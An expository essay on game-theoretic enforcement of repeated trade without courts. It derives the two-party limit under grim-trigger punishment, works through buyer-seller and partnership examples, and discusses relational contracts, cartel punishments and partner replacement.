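# Bilateral and multilateral enforcement in repeated trade: the limit that grim-trigger punishment sets on exchange

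## Trade that no court enforces

Game theorists model repeated trade as two people doing business again and again, with either able to cheat on any deal. If no court enforces their deals, their only reason to keep their word is the business they still expect to do. Under *bilateral enforcement*, only the cheated partner punishes, usually by refusing to trade again. Under *multilateral enforcement*, people the cheat never harmed also punish. Both work only up to a certain size of deal, beyond which a trader gains more by cheating once than by staying in good standing. The theory works out this limit and what can change it.

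Effective courts are rarer than most economic theory assumes. In *On Modes of Economic Governance*, Dixit (2001) points out that only a few advanced countries have come close to an objective legal system, and only recently. Economic life has gone on everywhere else without one. He repeats what a Sicilian cattle-breeder told Diego Gambetta, who was studying the mafia. When the butcher comes to buy an animal, the breeder wants to pass off a poor one, the butcher wants to get out of paying, and each knows what the other wants. So both pay a man named Peppe to make them keep the bargain.

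A breeder and a butcher who will meet again next month may be able to do without Peppe. Economists have long relied on the idea that a firm that depends on repeat sales has a reason to keep its customers satisfied even if nobody would enforce the contract. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, trace this idea back to Hayek and Marshall.

### A single deal

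Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, boil such a deal down to two choices. The buyer chooses a payment p. The seller chooses how much to deliver, q, which can stand for quantity or for quality, and bears a cost c(q). A delivery of q is worth q to the buyer, so the payoffs are:

- buyer: q − p
- seller: p − c(q)

Delivering nothing costs the seller nothing, and the first small amount of output costs almost nothing. Cost then rises faster the more the seller delivers (c is strictly convex), so the cost per unit, c(q)/q, also rises with q. Cost therefore takes up a larger share of the value in a large deal than in a small one. Ali and Miller also assume that the joint gain, q − c(q), grows with q over the whole range they consider, so the pair would always like to trade more, and any limit on trade has to come from the difficulty of enforcing it.

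The cost function c(q) = q² meets these conditions for q up to one half. Suppose the two agree on q = 0.4 at a price of 0.25. The seller's cost is 0.16, so she gains 0.09, and the buyer gains 0.15.

If the buyer and seller act at the same moment, once, and never meet again, each does better by giving less, whatever the other does. The buyer therefore pays nothing and the seller delivers nothing, although both would have gained from trade. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side chooses from a continuous range of amounts instead of between two options.

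To *shirk* is to pay, deliver or work less than agreed. In the example, the buyer gains 0.25 by shirking, which is the price he keeps, and the seller gains 0.16, which is the cost she saves. Moral hazard is *two-sided* when both parties can gain by shirking and *one-sided* when only one can, for instance because the other has to move first.

### The value of the next meeting

Let the same two people meet repeatedly. In Ali and Miller's model they meet at random moments, at an average rate of λ meetings per unit of time, and the time already spent waiting tells them nothing about how much longer they will wait (a Poisson process). Both discount the future at rate r, so a unit received at time t is worth e^(−rt) today. Averaging over all possible waiting times gives today's value of one unit received at the next meeting:

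β = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) · λe^(−λt) dt = λ/(r + λ)

A unit at the meeting after that is worth β², a unit at the next is worth β³, and so on. One unit at every future meeting is therefore worth β + β² + β³ + … = β/(1 − β), which simplifies to λ/r.

If a pair meets once a year on average and r = 0.5, then β = 2/3, and a unit at every future meeting is worth 2 today. The discount rate r can include both impatience and the risk that the relationship ends for reasons unrelated to cheating. A rate of 50% a year would look absurd for impatience alone, but traders who discount at 10% a year and whose relationships break up by accident at a rate of 0.4 a year have r = 0.5. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, also include that risk in their model's discount factor. If the same pair met monthly, β would be 0.96 and the future stream would be worth 24. Meeting more often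 has the same effect as greater patience, since only the ratio λ/r matters.

### Ending the relationship as a threat

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) writes that each party to such an agreement decides alone whether to continue, and stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. In a book chapter of the same title, Telser (1987) adds that the injured party's only recourse is to end the agreement. No outsider decides whether a violation occurred or assesses the damage.

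Turned around, Telser's rule is an *incentive constraint*: the gain from shirking now must be no greater than the future value lost by it. What a shirker loses depends on how the partner responds. The simplest response is the *grim trigger*, a strategy of cooperating until someone shirks and never cooperating again afterwards. Since any shortfall, however small, ends the relationship, a trader who means to shirk may as well give nothing at all. If both traders use grim trigger, the constraints are:

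- buyer: p ≤ (λ/r)(q − p)
- seller: c(q) ≤ (λ/r)(p − c(q))

With λ/r = 2, the deal at q = 0.4 and p = 0.25 narrowly passes. The buyer would save 0.25 by cheating but lose future trade worth 0.30. The seller would save 0.16 but lose 0.18.

A threat deters shirking only if the person making it would carry it out. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody gains by changing only their own. In a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, the strategies must remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which somebody has already shirked. This rules out threats that a player would not carry out. Grim trigger's punishment meets this requirement because once the buyer expects the seller to deliver nothing forever, his best reply is to pay nothing, and once the seller expects no payment, her best reply is to deliver nothing.

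There is also a limit to how far any punishment can lower a player's payoff. A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff that others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In this trade it is zero for both buyer and seller. The buyer can always refuse to pay, so nobody can push him below zero, and the seller can hold him there by sending nothing. Ghosh and Ray observe that in games like this one the minmax payoff equals what the players get when they play only once. Grim trigger therefore reduces a shirker to the minmax payoff.

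The strategy is older than the published theory of repeated games. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two people play an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. Both players defected, as equilibrium theory predicted, in only 14 rounds, and both cooperated in 60. Flood concluded that the theory did not describe how people behave. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, reprints John Nash's reply to Flood. Nash objected that a hundred rounds with the same opponent are one long game, and he described a pair of strategies for it in which each player cooperates until the other stops, then never cooperates again. He said these would be in equilibrium if the game had no definite stopping point or went on for ever with interest on the payoffs.

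Nash's proviso also matters for trade. If both parties know which deal will be the last, neither can lose future trade by shirking in it, so both shirk. Their conduct in the deal before it then can't affect the last one, so they shirk there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. It doesn't apply when traders meet at random with no fixed end.

Two decades after Nash's reply, Friedman (1971), in *A non-cooperative equilibrium for supergames*, worked out what such threats can achieve when players discount the future. A "supergame" is an ordinary game repeated without end. Friedman had in mind oligopolists who compete year after year. He proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the one-off game if they threaten to return to that equilibrium for good if anyone deviates.

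### Who does the punishing

Under bilateral enforcement, what Ann and Bob do when they meet depends only on their history with each other. Under multilateral enforcement, Ann has more to fear from cheating Bob, because her other partners would also punish her (Ali and Miller 2016, *Ostracism and Forgiveness*). In Ali and Miller's models, outsiders see neither when a pair meets nor what the two do, so they must learn of the cheating some other way before they can punish it.

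Bilateral enforcement does not need such information, but it assumes that a trader cannot replace a lost partner. Ghosh and Ray study a large anonymous population in which a cheat can leave and freely find a new partner who does not know his record. There, the threat of ending the relationship deters nobody if a new one would be just as good from the first day. In the buyer-seller game, each pair is fixed, so a trader who ruins a relationship has one fewer, and the threat has its full force.

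### How patient, or how much?

In repeated trade, we can ask how patient the traders must be to honour a given deal. A similar but distinct question is how large a deal they can honour, given their patience.

Most textbook treatments fix the payoffs of the game in advance, so they focus on how patient the players must be. In the prisoner's dilemma in Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, grim trigger can sustain cooperation once the discount factor reaches one half. Below that, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every period. The deal at q = 0.4 and p = 0.25 also requires a minimum discount factor. Rearranging the two incentive constraints gives p/q = 0.625 ≤ β for the buyer and c(q)/p = 0.64 ≤ β for the seller, so a pair with β = 2/3 can honour the deal but a pair with β = 0.6 cannot.

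The second pair could still agree on a smaller deal. The size of a trade or joint effort is its *stakes*. Because c(q)/q shrinks towards zero as q does, any pair with any concern for the future can sustain some trade if the partners choose the stakes themselves. The question is then how much they can sustain. The *two-party limit* is the highest constant level of trade that bilateral enforcement can support, and it depends on β and on the shape of the cost function.

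A second example in Ali and Miller's 2016 paper shows the trade-off even more plainly. Two partners each choose an effort a, which lowers their own payoff by a² and raises the other's by a + a². If both work, each gets a. A partner who shirks while the other works gets a + a², so the gain from shirking is a². At a = 0.1 that gain is a tenth of the payoff each gets when both work, and at a = 3 it is three times that payoff. *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies* (Ali and Miller, 2013) assumes the same property in general: as the stakes grow, the ratio of the gain from shirking to the stakes rises without limit.

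This is why the best-known results on repeated games do not settle how much a pair can trade. A *folk theorem*, so called because the first one was widely known in the field before anyone wrote it down, says that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in two-player games this also holds for subgame-perfect equilibrium. How patient the players must be depends on the payoffs chosen. Applied to the buyer and seller, the theorem allows any q, because for any price between c(q) and q, both p/q and c(q)/p are below one, and some β is high enough to satisfy both constraints. But this does not show how much a pair whose β is fixed at 2/3 can trade. In their 2013 paper, Ali and Miller call a folk theorem "considerably less interesting" for their purposes, because partners with unlimited patience could sustain trade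 without their neighbours punishing anyone.

Some deals come in only one size. A butcher cannot buy a third of a live cow, and for him the patience question may be the right one. But many relationships can shrink or grow, because traders can vary their orders, lenders their loans, and partners their effort. Ghosh and Ray added such *variable stakes* to the theory in 1996, in a study of strangers who start with a small test of each other and increase cooperation if it goes well. Ali and Miller instead used variable stakes to hold r and λ fixed and measure an enforcement arrangement by the amount of trade it supports. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) appeal to this framework in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* when they ask which relationships a community polices better than a fixed pair does.

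Assuming fixed stakes would also prejudge whether third parties matter to enforcement. Suppose a group shuns cheats for good, and all but two members have cheated. The two innocent members can then trade only with each other. If the fixed deal size is too large for a lone pair to honour, their trade stops, and if it is small enough, they never needed the group to enforce it. Ali and Miller make this point in the 2016 paper to explain why they let partners scale a deal down when fewer people remain to enforce it.

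## The most that two parties can trade when both can shirk

In Ali and Miller's model, the buyer and the seller each have an incentive constraint, and the price appears in both. A high price tempts the buyer to withhold payment, and a low price gives the seller too little reason to deliver. In a small deal, a range of prices keeps both traders honest. This range narrows as the deal grows, and the two-party limit is the deal size at which only one price is left.

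### From two constraints to one limit

The buyer's constraint under grim trigger is:

p ≤ (λ/r)(q − p)

Multiplying by r and collecting the terms in p gives (r + λ)p ≤ λq. Dividing by r + λ then gives:

p ≤ βq

The same steps turn the seller's constraint, c(q) ≤ (λ/r)(p − c(q)), into:

c(q) ≤ βp

The buyer therefore pays no more than βq, and the seller delivers for no less than c(q)/β. A price that satisfies both traders exists only if c(q)/β ≤ βq, or:

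c(q)/q ≤ β²

Cost per unit, c(q)/q, starts near zero and rises with q, so this inequality holds up to one particular delivery and fails for anything larger. Ali and Miller find that delivery by setting both constraints to equality:

c(q)/q = β² = (λ/(r + λ))²

Both constraints bind at the limit, because the pair could use any slack to trade more. If the buyer strictly preferred paying to shirking, the two could raise the price a little. The seller would then have more to lose by shirking and would be willing to deliver slightly more.

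The pair with c(q) = q² and β = 2/3, who traded 0.4 at a price of 0.25, were close to their limit. Their cost per unit is q, so the most they can trade is 4/9, or about 0.444, at a price of about 0.296.

### Where the square comes from

The two traders act at the same time, so the buyer receives today's delivery whether or not he pays. Paying secures him the delivery at the next meeting, which is worth βq to him today, even if he shirks then. The condition p ≤ βq therefore means that the next delivery is worth at least as much to him today as the payment that secures it. The comparison is the same at every meeting, so a buyer who finds it worthwhile to pay once will always pay.

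The seller's position is similar. She bears the cost of delivering today to secure a payment at the next meeting, which is worth βp to her. The buyer makes that payment to secure a delivery one meeting after that. The delivery that ultimately justifies the seller's cost therefore comes two meetings later, so its value is multiplied by β².

The limit contains one factor of β for each trader. Ali and Miller give both traders the same discount rate, but the derivation also works if the buyer has a factor β₁ and the seller a factor β₂. The limit is then c(q)/q = β₁β₂. If one factor is 1/2 and the other 1/3, cost can be at most a sixth of value, and the size of the deal is the same whichever trader is more patient. The price is β₁q, so it is higher when the buyer is the more patient trader.

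If only one trader could shirk, only that trader's factor would remain. Ali and Miller remark in the 2020 working-paper version that two-sided moral hazard makes cooperation harder to support because it adds a second constraint. The buyer could keep the payment that rewards the seller for delivering.

### A buyer and a seller

The first running example has c(q) = q²/2, λ = 1 and r = 2. With λ = 1, the pair meets once a year on average. The high r means that either the traders are very impatient or their relationship is likely to break up for other reasons. Then β = 1/3 and β² = 1/9. The cost per unit, q/2, equals β² at the limit, so the most they can trade is q = 2/9, or about 0.222, at a price of βq = 2/27, or about 0.074.

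Both constraints hold with equality:

- The buyer would save 2/27 by shirking and lose future gains worth ½ × (2/9 − 2/27) = 2/27.
- The seller would save 2/81 by shirking and lose future gains worth ½ × (2/27 − 2/81) = 2/81.

The joint gain, q − q²/2, is largest at q = 1, the efficient level. The pair would trade that much if a court could enforce the deal at no cost. Without a court, they trade less than a quarter of that amount.

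| Delivery q | Seller's cost | Lowest price at which she delivers | Highest price that he pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| 2/9 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.135 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.333 |

At q = 0.3, no price works. The buyer is willing to pay at most 0.10, but at that price the seller would save 0.045 by shirking and lose only 0.0275. The seller needs at least 0.135 to deliver, but at that price the buyer would save 0.135 by shirking and lose only 0.0825. At any price in between, both would shirk. At 0.12, for example, the buyer would save 0.12 and lose 0.09, while the seller would save 0.045 and lose 0.0375.

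The efficient deal is much further from being enforceable. To deliver q = 1, the seller would need a price of 1.5, which is more than the delivery is worth.

At the limit the two share a joint gain of about 0.198 per meeting, or 40% of the 0.5 they could share at the efficient level. The buyer gets three times as much as the seller (0.148 against 0.049) because he could save three times as much by shirking, so he needs three times as much future gain to keep him honest. Bargaining skill doesn't affect this split. With a smaller delivery, they can bargain over the price within a range. At q = 0.1, for example, any price between 0.015 and 0.033 will keep both honest.

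The traders in this example would want to trade at the limit, because neither can do better with any smaller deal, even at the most favourable price the other will honour. A more patient pair may disagree about whether to go that far. With c(q) = q² and β = 2/3, the buyer gains 0.148 per meeting at the limit of 4/9, but he would gain 0.167 from a delivery of 1/3 at a price of 1/6, which the seller would also honour. Although the joint gain is still larger at the limit, the pair may settle on less than the most they can enforce.

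### Two partners who both work

The second running example is the partnership from Ali and Miller's 2016 paper, in which effort a costs a² and gives the other partner a + a². The partners are in identical positions, so one constraint covers both, and no price is involved:

a² ≤ (λ/r)a

Dividing by a gives the limit a = λ/r. If λ = r = 1, the limit is 1, where a partner who shirks gains 1 and loses future cooperation worth 1. At a = 0.5 the gain is 0.25 and the loss is 0.5, so the partners keep working. At a = 1.2 the gain is 1.44 and the loss is 1.2, so a partner would shirk.

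In both examples, the product of two ratios can't exceed β², although β² doesn't appear in the formula. Each ratio is the cost to one party of what it gives, divided by the value to the other party of what it receives. The limit follows from multiplying the two constraints together.

In the partnership, both ratios are a²/(a + a²). At a = 1, effort that costs 1 gives the partner 2, so each ratio is 1/2, which is also the value of β when λ = r. In the buyer-seller game, the buyer's ratio is always one, because a payment costs the buyer exactly what it gives the seller. The whole margin must therefore come from the delivery, so with the same β its cost can be at most a quarter of its value.

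The partnership also has no efficient level of effort, because each partner's payoff from mutual effort, a, keeps rising as effort rises. The limit therefore binds however patient the partners are. Ali and Miller (2013) point out that payoffs in a single meeting have no upper bound and that only the incentive constraints keep equilibrium payoffs finite.

In Ali and Miller's formal model, both partners propose stakes when they meet, the lower proposal sets the stakes, and each partner then decides whether to work or shirk. The limit doesn't depend on this procedure. They note that similar results would hold if the partners averaged the two proposals or fixed the stakes once at the start. They also prove, in the online appendix to the 2016 paper, that no other threat within the pair can raise the limit if both partners always work.

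### Patience and the frequency of meetings

The table below shows how both limits change with r and λ. In the buyer-seller example, the limit is 2β² until it reaches the efficient level of 1.

| r | λ | β | Limit on trade, q | Share of the largest possible joint gain | Limit on effort, a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 15% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% | 1.00 |
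| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 99% | 2.00 |
| 0.414 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 100% | 2.41 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | no longer binds | 100% | 10.00 |

The limit on trade stops binding when 2β² = 1, which means β is about 0.71 and λ/r is about 2.41. A pair that meets once a year needs a discount rate of 0.41 or lower to reach this point, and a pair with r = 2 needs almost five meetings a year. A more patient pair still trades q = 1, but can do so over a wider range of prices. With one meeting a year and r = 0.1, neither trader gains by shirking at any price from 0.55 to 0.91.

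The squared term restricts trade most in weak relationships. When λ/r is small, β is close to λ/r, so halving the ratio cuts the limit on trade to nearly a quarter but only halves the limit on effort. Near the efficient level, the limit reduces the joint gain only slightly. At q = 0.89, the traders exchange 11% less than they would like but lose only about 1% of the joint gain, because the last units are worth little more than they cost to produce.

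Doubling λ raises the limit as much as halving r, but it also lets the pair trade twice as often. Starting from λ = 1 and r = 2, either change raises the joint gain per meeting from 0.198 to 0.375. The pair's average joint gain per year is then 0.375 if r was halved and 0.75 if λ was doubled.

The second figure assumes that a delivery is worth as much a day after the last one as a year after it. A butcher who visits the breeder twice as often does not need twice as many cattle, so the model can overstate what he gains from the extra visits. Splitting one large order into several small ones would still make the deal easier to enforce, because each trader could gain less by shirking at any one meeting and would have just as much future trade to lose.

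The assumption that meetings come at random moments matters less. In their online appendix, Ali and Miller also let partners meet only on regular dates. If δ is the discount factor from one date to the next and m is the chance that a pair meets on each date, the limit on effort becomes a = mδ/(1 − δ). For a pair with λ = r = 1 that can meet only on monthly dates, the limit is 0.92. With daily dates it is 0.997, almost the same as the continuous-time limit of 1. If a pair is certain to meet on every date, m = 1 and β is the ordinary discount factor δ.

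A trader's chance of replacing a lost partner has a much larger effect. Ghosh and Ray derive the highest constant level of cooperation when a trader without a partner finds a new one with probability α in each period and nobody knows about past cheating. In their formula, the possibility of replacement is equivalent to multiplying the discount factor by 1 − α. Applied to the effort example with δ = 1/2, the formula gives a limit of 1 if α is 0, 1/3 if α is 1/2, about 0.05 if α is 0.9, and 0 if α is 1.

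In the buyer-seller example, if both traders had an even chance of finding a replacement partner, each trader's β would halve and the limit would fall to a quarter of its value, from 2/9 to 1/18. Two traders who can only deal with each other can therefore trade more than an equally patient pair who can find other partners, as long as outsiders don't know about past cheating.

The derivation also assumes that each trader sees exactly what the other did. Real deals sometimes fail even when both sides act in good faith, and grim trigger would then end a relationship in which nobody had cheated. In Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model, such noise inevitably leads some players to stop cooperating, even in fixed partnerships. The values of 2/9 and λ/r are therefore what a pair can reach when no deal fails by accident.

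### Why there is a limit at all

A pair can enforce a delivery of 0.2 but not one of 0.3 because of the cost function as well as the pair's patience. Suppose cost is linear, so that c(q) = kq. The cost per unit is then k at any volume, and the condition c(q)/q ≤ β² becomes k ≤ β², which either every volume satisfies or none does.

With β = 1/3, the dividing line is k = 1/9. If each unit costs the seller 0.10, she needs a price of at least 0.30 per unit, and the buyer will pay up to 0.33. Only demand or the seller's capacity then limits how much they trade, because a larger deal raises the gain from shirking and the future loss in the same proportion. If each unit costs 0.12, the seller needs at least 0.36, which is more than the buyer will pay, so they can't trade even a tiny amount unless they become more patient or costs fall.

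An intermediate limit therefore exists only if cost rises faster than value, so that the gain from shirking outgrows the future gains that deter it. Ali and Miller's assumptions about c ensure this, and they also let even an impatient pair trade a little. If the cost were 0.2q + q²/2, cost per unit would start at 0.2, above the 1/9 that is the most the pair with β = 1/3 can sustain, so that pair would not trade.

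If trade is still possible, a fixed delivery cost sets a minimum deal size as well as a maximum. Suppose the seller must spend f on transport before she can deliver anything, so that her cost is f + q²/2 for any positive q. Enforcement depends on cost per unit, which is now high for small deals and falls before it rises, although marginal cost still rises with q. With β = 1/3 and f = 0.005, the pair can sustain deliveries between roughly 0.06 and 0.16. Trade becomes impossible once f exceeds about 0.006, a quarter of what the seller spends at the two-party limit when there is no fixed cost.

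Cost per unit of q can rise even when the seller can produce every physical unit at the same cost, as many sellers can. This is because q measures the delivery's value to the buyer, and buyers usually value additional units less. Suppose that x units cost the seller x and are worth √(2x) to the buyer. A delivery worth q then contains q²/2 units, so it costs q²/2, as in the first running example. A breeder who can raise every animal at the same cost therefore still faces a limit if the butcher values the third animal less than the first.

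Risk-sharing can work the same way. One application in Ali and Miller's 2016 paper is a pair who agree that whoever is richer at the time will help the other. If both dislike risk, the temptation to withhold help grows more than proportionally with the size of the transfer.

Ali and Miller make a corresponding assumption for partners who choose effort or some other common level of stakes. The gain from shirking is negligible relative to the stakes when they are very small, so every pair can cooperate a little. The ratio of gain to stakes grows without bound as the stakes rise, so every pair has a limit on how much it can cooperate.

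In the effort example, the limit depends on how the gain from shirking grows with effort, a. If the gain were 0.5a + a², a pair could cooperate only if λ/r were above 0.5, and its limit would be λ/r − 0.5. If the gain were 2a²/(1 + a), it would rise relative to a but never reach 2a, so any pair with λ/r of 2 or more could sustain any level of effort. A pair with λ/r = 1 would still have a limit of 1.

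## Whether another two-party threat does better than grim trigger

In these two games, no other two-party threat supports more trade than grim trigger, which ends the relationship after cheating. A cheated buyer could instead suspend trade for a few meetings or demand better terms, but the limits of 2/9 and λ/r would still hold.

### Why no threat is harsher

A milder threat supports less trade. In the first running example, c(q) = q²/2 and β = 1/3. If shirking stops trade for only one meeting, the buyer pays only if p ≤ β(q − p), and the seller delivers only if c(q) ≤ β(p − c(q)). The most they can trade falls from 2/9, or 0.222, under grim trigger to 0.125. The maximum is 0.189 if the suspension lasts two meetings and 0.221 if it lasts five. This pair is so impatient that losing the sixth and later meetings as well adds almost nothing to the threat.

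No two-party threat can be harsher than grim trigger, because grim trigger already holds a trader who cheats to the minmax payoff of zero. No equilibrium can give either trader less than that, so grim trigger's punishment is the worst equilibrium for both.

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) proves that players in a repeated game need no punishment other than the worst equilibrium for the offender. Suppose that two players sustain cooperation with a different punishment for each kind of offence. If they replace each punishment with the offender's worst equilibrium, the offender loses at least as much as before, so the cooperation survives. A pair therefore needs only three plans: one for when nobody cheats, one for when the first player cheats, and one for when the second does. In the trading game, the last two plans are both never to trade again.

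Other punishments can match grim trigger. *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* (Ali, Miller and Yang, 2017) describes one in which the cheat works once and gets nothing in return, after which cooperation resumes. Like grim trigger, this leaves the cheat with a payoff of zero, so it supports the same effort.

Abreu's result shows which threat to use, but not how much cooperation it can support. Ali and Miller show that partners who always work equally hard can't do better by letting their effort depend on what has happened so far. Let ā be the highest effort that the partners make at any meeting, after any history. A partner who shirks at that meeting gains ā² but loses future cooperation, which is worth at most ā per meeting, or (λ/r)ā in total. The partner will therefore work only if ā² ≤ (λ/r)ā, so ā can't exceed λ/r, which is also the limit for constant effort.

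The argument needs some ceiling on effort, however high. Suppose β = 1/2 and the partners promise to double their effort at every meeting. Every future meeting is then worth as much today as the current one, so the promised future is infinitely valuable and outweighs any gain from shirking. Ali and Miller exclude such equilibria as unreasonable by assuming that the stakes have an upper bound.

### Trade that varies from meeting to meeting

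A buyer and a seller don't give each other the same thing, so Ali and Miller's argument does not carry over to them directly. The buyer is most tempted to cheat at the meeting with the highest price, which need not be the one with the largest delivery. Ali and Miller don't discuss schedules that exploit this, but the two incentive constraints are enough to test such schedules.

One such schedule separates payment from delivery. The buyer pays at one meeting, the seller delivers at the next, and so on in turn. When the buyer is due to pay, he compares p with a delivery one meeting later, a payment two meetings later, and so on:

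p ≤ (βq − β²p)/(1 − β²)

This simplifies to p ≤ βq. The seller's constraint likewise becomes c(q) ≤ βp, so the limit is again c(q)/q = β². In the running example, the seller can still deliver no more than 2/9 and now does so only at every second meeting, which halves the joint gain. The schedule doesn't help because each party still waits one meeting for its reward, as it does when they exchange simultaneously. The result would differ if the seller could see the payment before deciding whether to deliver at the same meeting, because the buyer could then gain nothing by withholding it.

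A schedule of alternating large and small trades does a little better in one respect. Suppose that the pair trades 0.2322 at a price of 0.0600, then 0.18 at a price of 0.0771, and keeps alternating:

| | Large trade | Small trade |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.2322 | 0.1800 |
| Price | 0.0600 | 0.0771 |
| Buyer saves by shirking | 0.0600 | 0.0771 |
| Buyer loses in future trade | 0.0601 | 0.0774 |
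| Seller saves by shirking | 0.02696 | 0.01620 |
| Seller loses in future trade | 0.02697 | 0.02000 |

Neither party gains by shirking at either meeting, although the large trade exceeds 2/9. The seller is most tempted to shirk at the large trade, and her best meeting comes next, when she gets a higher price for a smaller delivery. The buyer is most tempted when the price is high, and his best meeting comes right after.

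But the average delivery is 0.2061, which is below 2/9, and the average joint gain per meeting falls from 0.198 to 0.185. No repeating schedule can raise the average delivery above the limit. Let q̄, p̄ and c̄ be the average delivery, price and cost over one full cycle. Averaging each party's constraints gives p̄ ≤ βq̄ and c̄ ≤ βp̄, so c̄ ≤ β²q̄. Because cost rises faster than the delivery, a varying delivery costs more on average than a constant one with the same average. The average of a varying delivery must therefore be smaller than the largest constant delivery the pair could sustain.

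The two-party limit therefore applies to constant trade. A pair can exceed it at a particular meeting by trading less at others. When both partners work, each can exceed it at some meetings if they take turns at the harder job. When λ = r, the limit on equal effort is 1, but one partner can work at 1.05 while the other works at 0.88 if they swap roles at every meeting.

The timing of rewards matters in other agreements too. In *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Ray studies a principal who can commit to the current agreement and an agent who can break it. He shows that every efficient sequence of agreements eventually reaches the terms best for the agent. Future rewards give the agent a reason to keep the agreement now.

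### Payments that shift the gains

If the parties can pay each other, they can adjust their rewards at each meeting instead of waiting for a better one. Economists call an agreement that rests on the value of the relationship a *relational contract*. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) studies such contracts between a firm and a worker, where the firm can promise a bonus for good work but no court will enforce the promise.

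Let the worker's effort cost c, the promised bonus be b, and the future gains per meeting be u for the worker and v for the firm. If either breaks the agreement, the relationship ends. The constraints are:

- worker: c ≤ b + (λ/r)u
- firm: b ≤ (λ/r)v

A larger bonus makes the worker more willing to work and the firm less willing to pay. If we add the two constraints together, the bonus cancels out:

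c ≤ (λ/r)(u + v)

Only the joint future gain now matters, because if this pooled constraint holds, some bonus will satisfy both parties however they divide the gains. A worker who gets almost nothing from the relationship beyond the bonus will still work if the firm has enough to lose by withholding it.

Pooling helps when one party is more tempted than the other. Suppose two partners with λ = r each gain a per meeting when both work, but Ann gains 3a² by shirking while Bob gains only a². Without transfers, Ann's constraint limits them to a = 1/3, where Bob would lose far more by shirking than he would gain. With transfers, they can reach a = 1/2 if Bob pays Ann 0.125 after each meeting in which both work. Their combined temptation is then 1, which equals their combined future gain. In the second running example, the partners are equally tempted, so neither has slack to share and transfers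 don't raise the limit.

The buyer and seller in the first example already use money, but paying it creates a temptation of its own. Adding their constraints gives:

p + c(q) ≤ (λ/r)(q − c(q))

The price stays in the sum because the buyer pays without knowing whether the seller has delivered. In Levin's model the firm sees the work before paying, so the bonus it is tempted to withhold also rewards the worker at the same meeting. If the buyer likewise saw the goods before paying, the limit would contain one factor of β instead of two.

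Levin finds that with such transfers, the best contracts can often be stationary, with the same terms at every meeting. The parties can reward good work with an immediate payment instead of equally valuable better terms later. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) extend this to games in which circumstances change over time and the players may observe each other imperfectly. They show that equilibria with a stationary structure and brief, harsh punishments can achieve every payoff possible in any equilibrium based on public information.

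The pooled constraint also limits the gap between a firm's highest and lowest payments for performance, because the firm can't credibly promise a bonus worth more than the relationship. Levin shows that when effort is hidden, the best contract uses just two levels of pay, set as far apart as the constraint allows. The firm pays the full bonus for performance above some standard and no bonus below it.

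### Punishments worse than no cooperation

Ali and Miller point out that when either party can end the relationship, doing so typically holds the other to the minmax payoff. In other games, players earn something even without cooperating, and a punishment can take that away too.

Cartels are the standard case. If a cartel breaks down, its members usually still make some profit as competitors, but each could lose that profit if the others flooded the market. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, showed that the best symmetric punishment in such games is a stick and a carrot. After a deviation, every firm overproduces for a while, including those that did nothing wrong, and then all return to collusion. If a firm refuses to take part in the punishment, it starts again.

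MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application: Implicit Cartels* works through a version in which the price is one minus total output, or zero if output is higher than one. If two firms with a production cost of 0.01 per unit compete, each produces 0.33 and earns 0.109 per period. If they share the monopoly output, each produces 0.2475 and earns 0.1225. Under grim trigger, they compete in every period after a deviation, so a firm that cheats still earns 0.109 in each of those periods. The firms can sustain the monopoly output only if their discount factor is at least 0.53.

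With a stick-and-carrot punishment, a discount factor of 0.11 is enough to sustain the monopoly output. If a firm deviates, each firm produces 1.53 for one period, which drives the price to zero and causes each to lose 0.0153. They then return to the monopoly output, and the expected profits just offset the loss. A firm that cheats therefore faces a future worth zero instead of 0.109 per period. Under grim trigger, the same firms could reduce their output only from 0.33 to about 0.31.

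The firms put up with the loss because refusing would only delay the return to monopoly profits. A breeder and a butcher could use the same kind of punishment, but it wouldn't let them trade more, because the butcher can refuse any punishment that would leave him worse off than not trading.

### Cheats who can find new partners

In Ghosh and Ray's model of an anonymous population, a cheat can leave and find a new partner, so no punishment within the old relationship can push the cheat's payoff below the value of a new one. Separation is still the harshest threat, but the cheat loses less from it than if no other partner were available.

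Partners can restore some of the threat by making new relationships less attractive at first. Suppose the partners in the effort example have a discount factor of 1/2 and can always find someone new by the next period. New partners do nothing at their first meeting and work at effort 1/2 from then on. A partner who shirks gains 0.25 but then has another first meeting with a stranger, and so loses effort worth 0.5 in the next period. That loss is worth 0.25 today, which is just enough to deter shirking.

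More effort requires a longer wait. At an effort of 0.8, the gain from shirking is 0.64, and new partners have to waste three meetings for the loss from starting again to outweigh it. A new relationship is then worth 0.2, compared with 0.5 if the partners waste one meeting and work at 1/2. In this example, Ghosh and Ray's formula for the best rule gives an effort of 1/2. A pair with no alternative partners could work at effort 1 from the first day.

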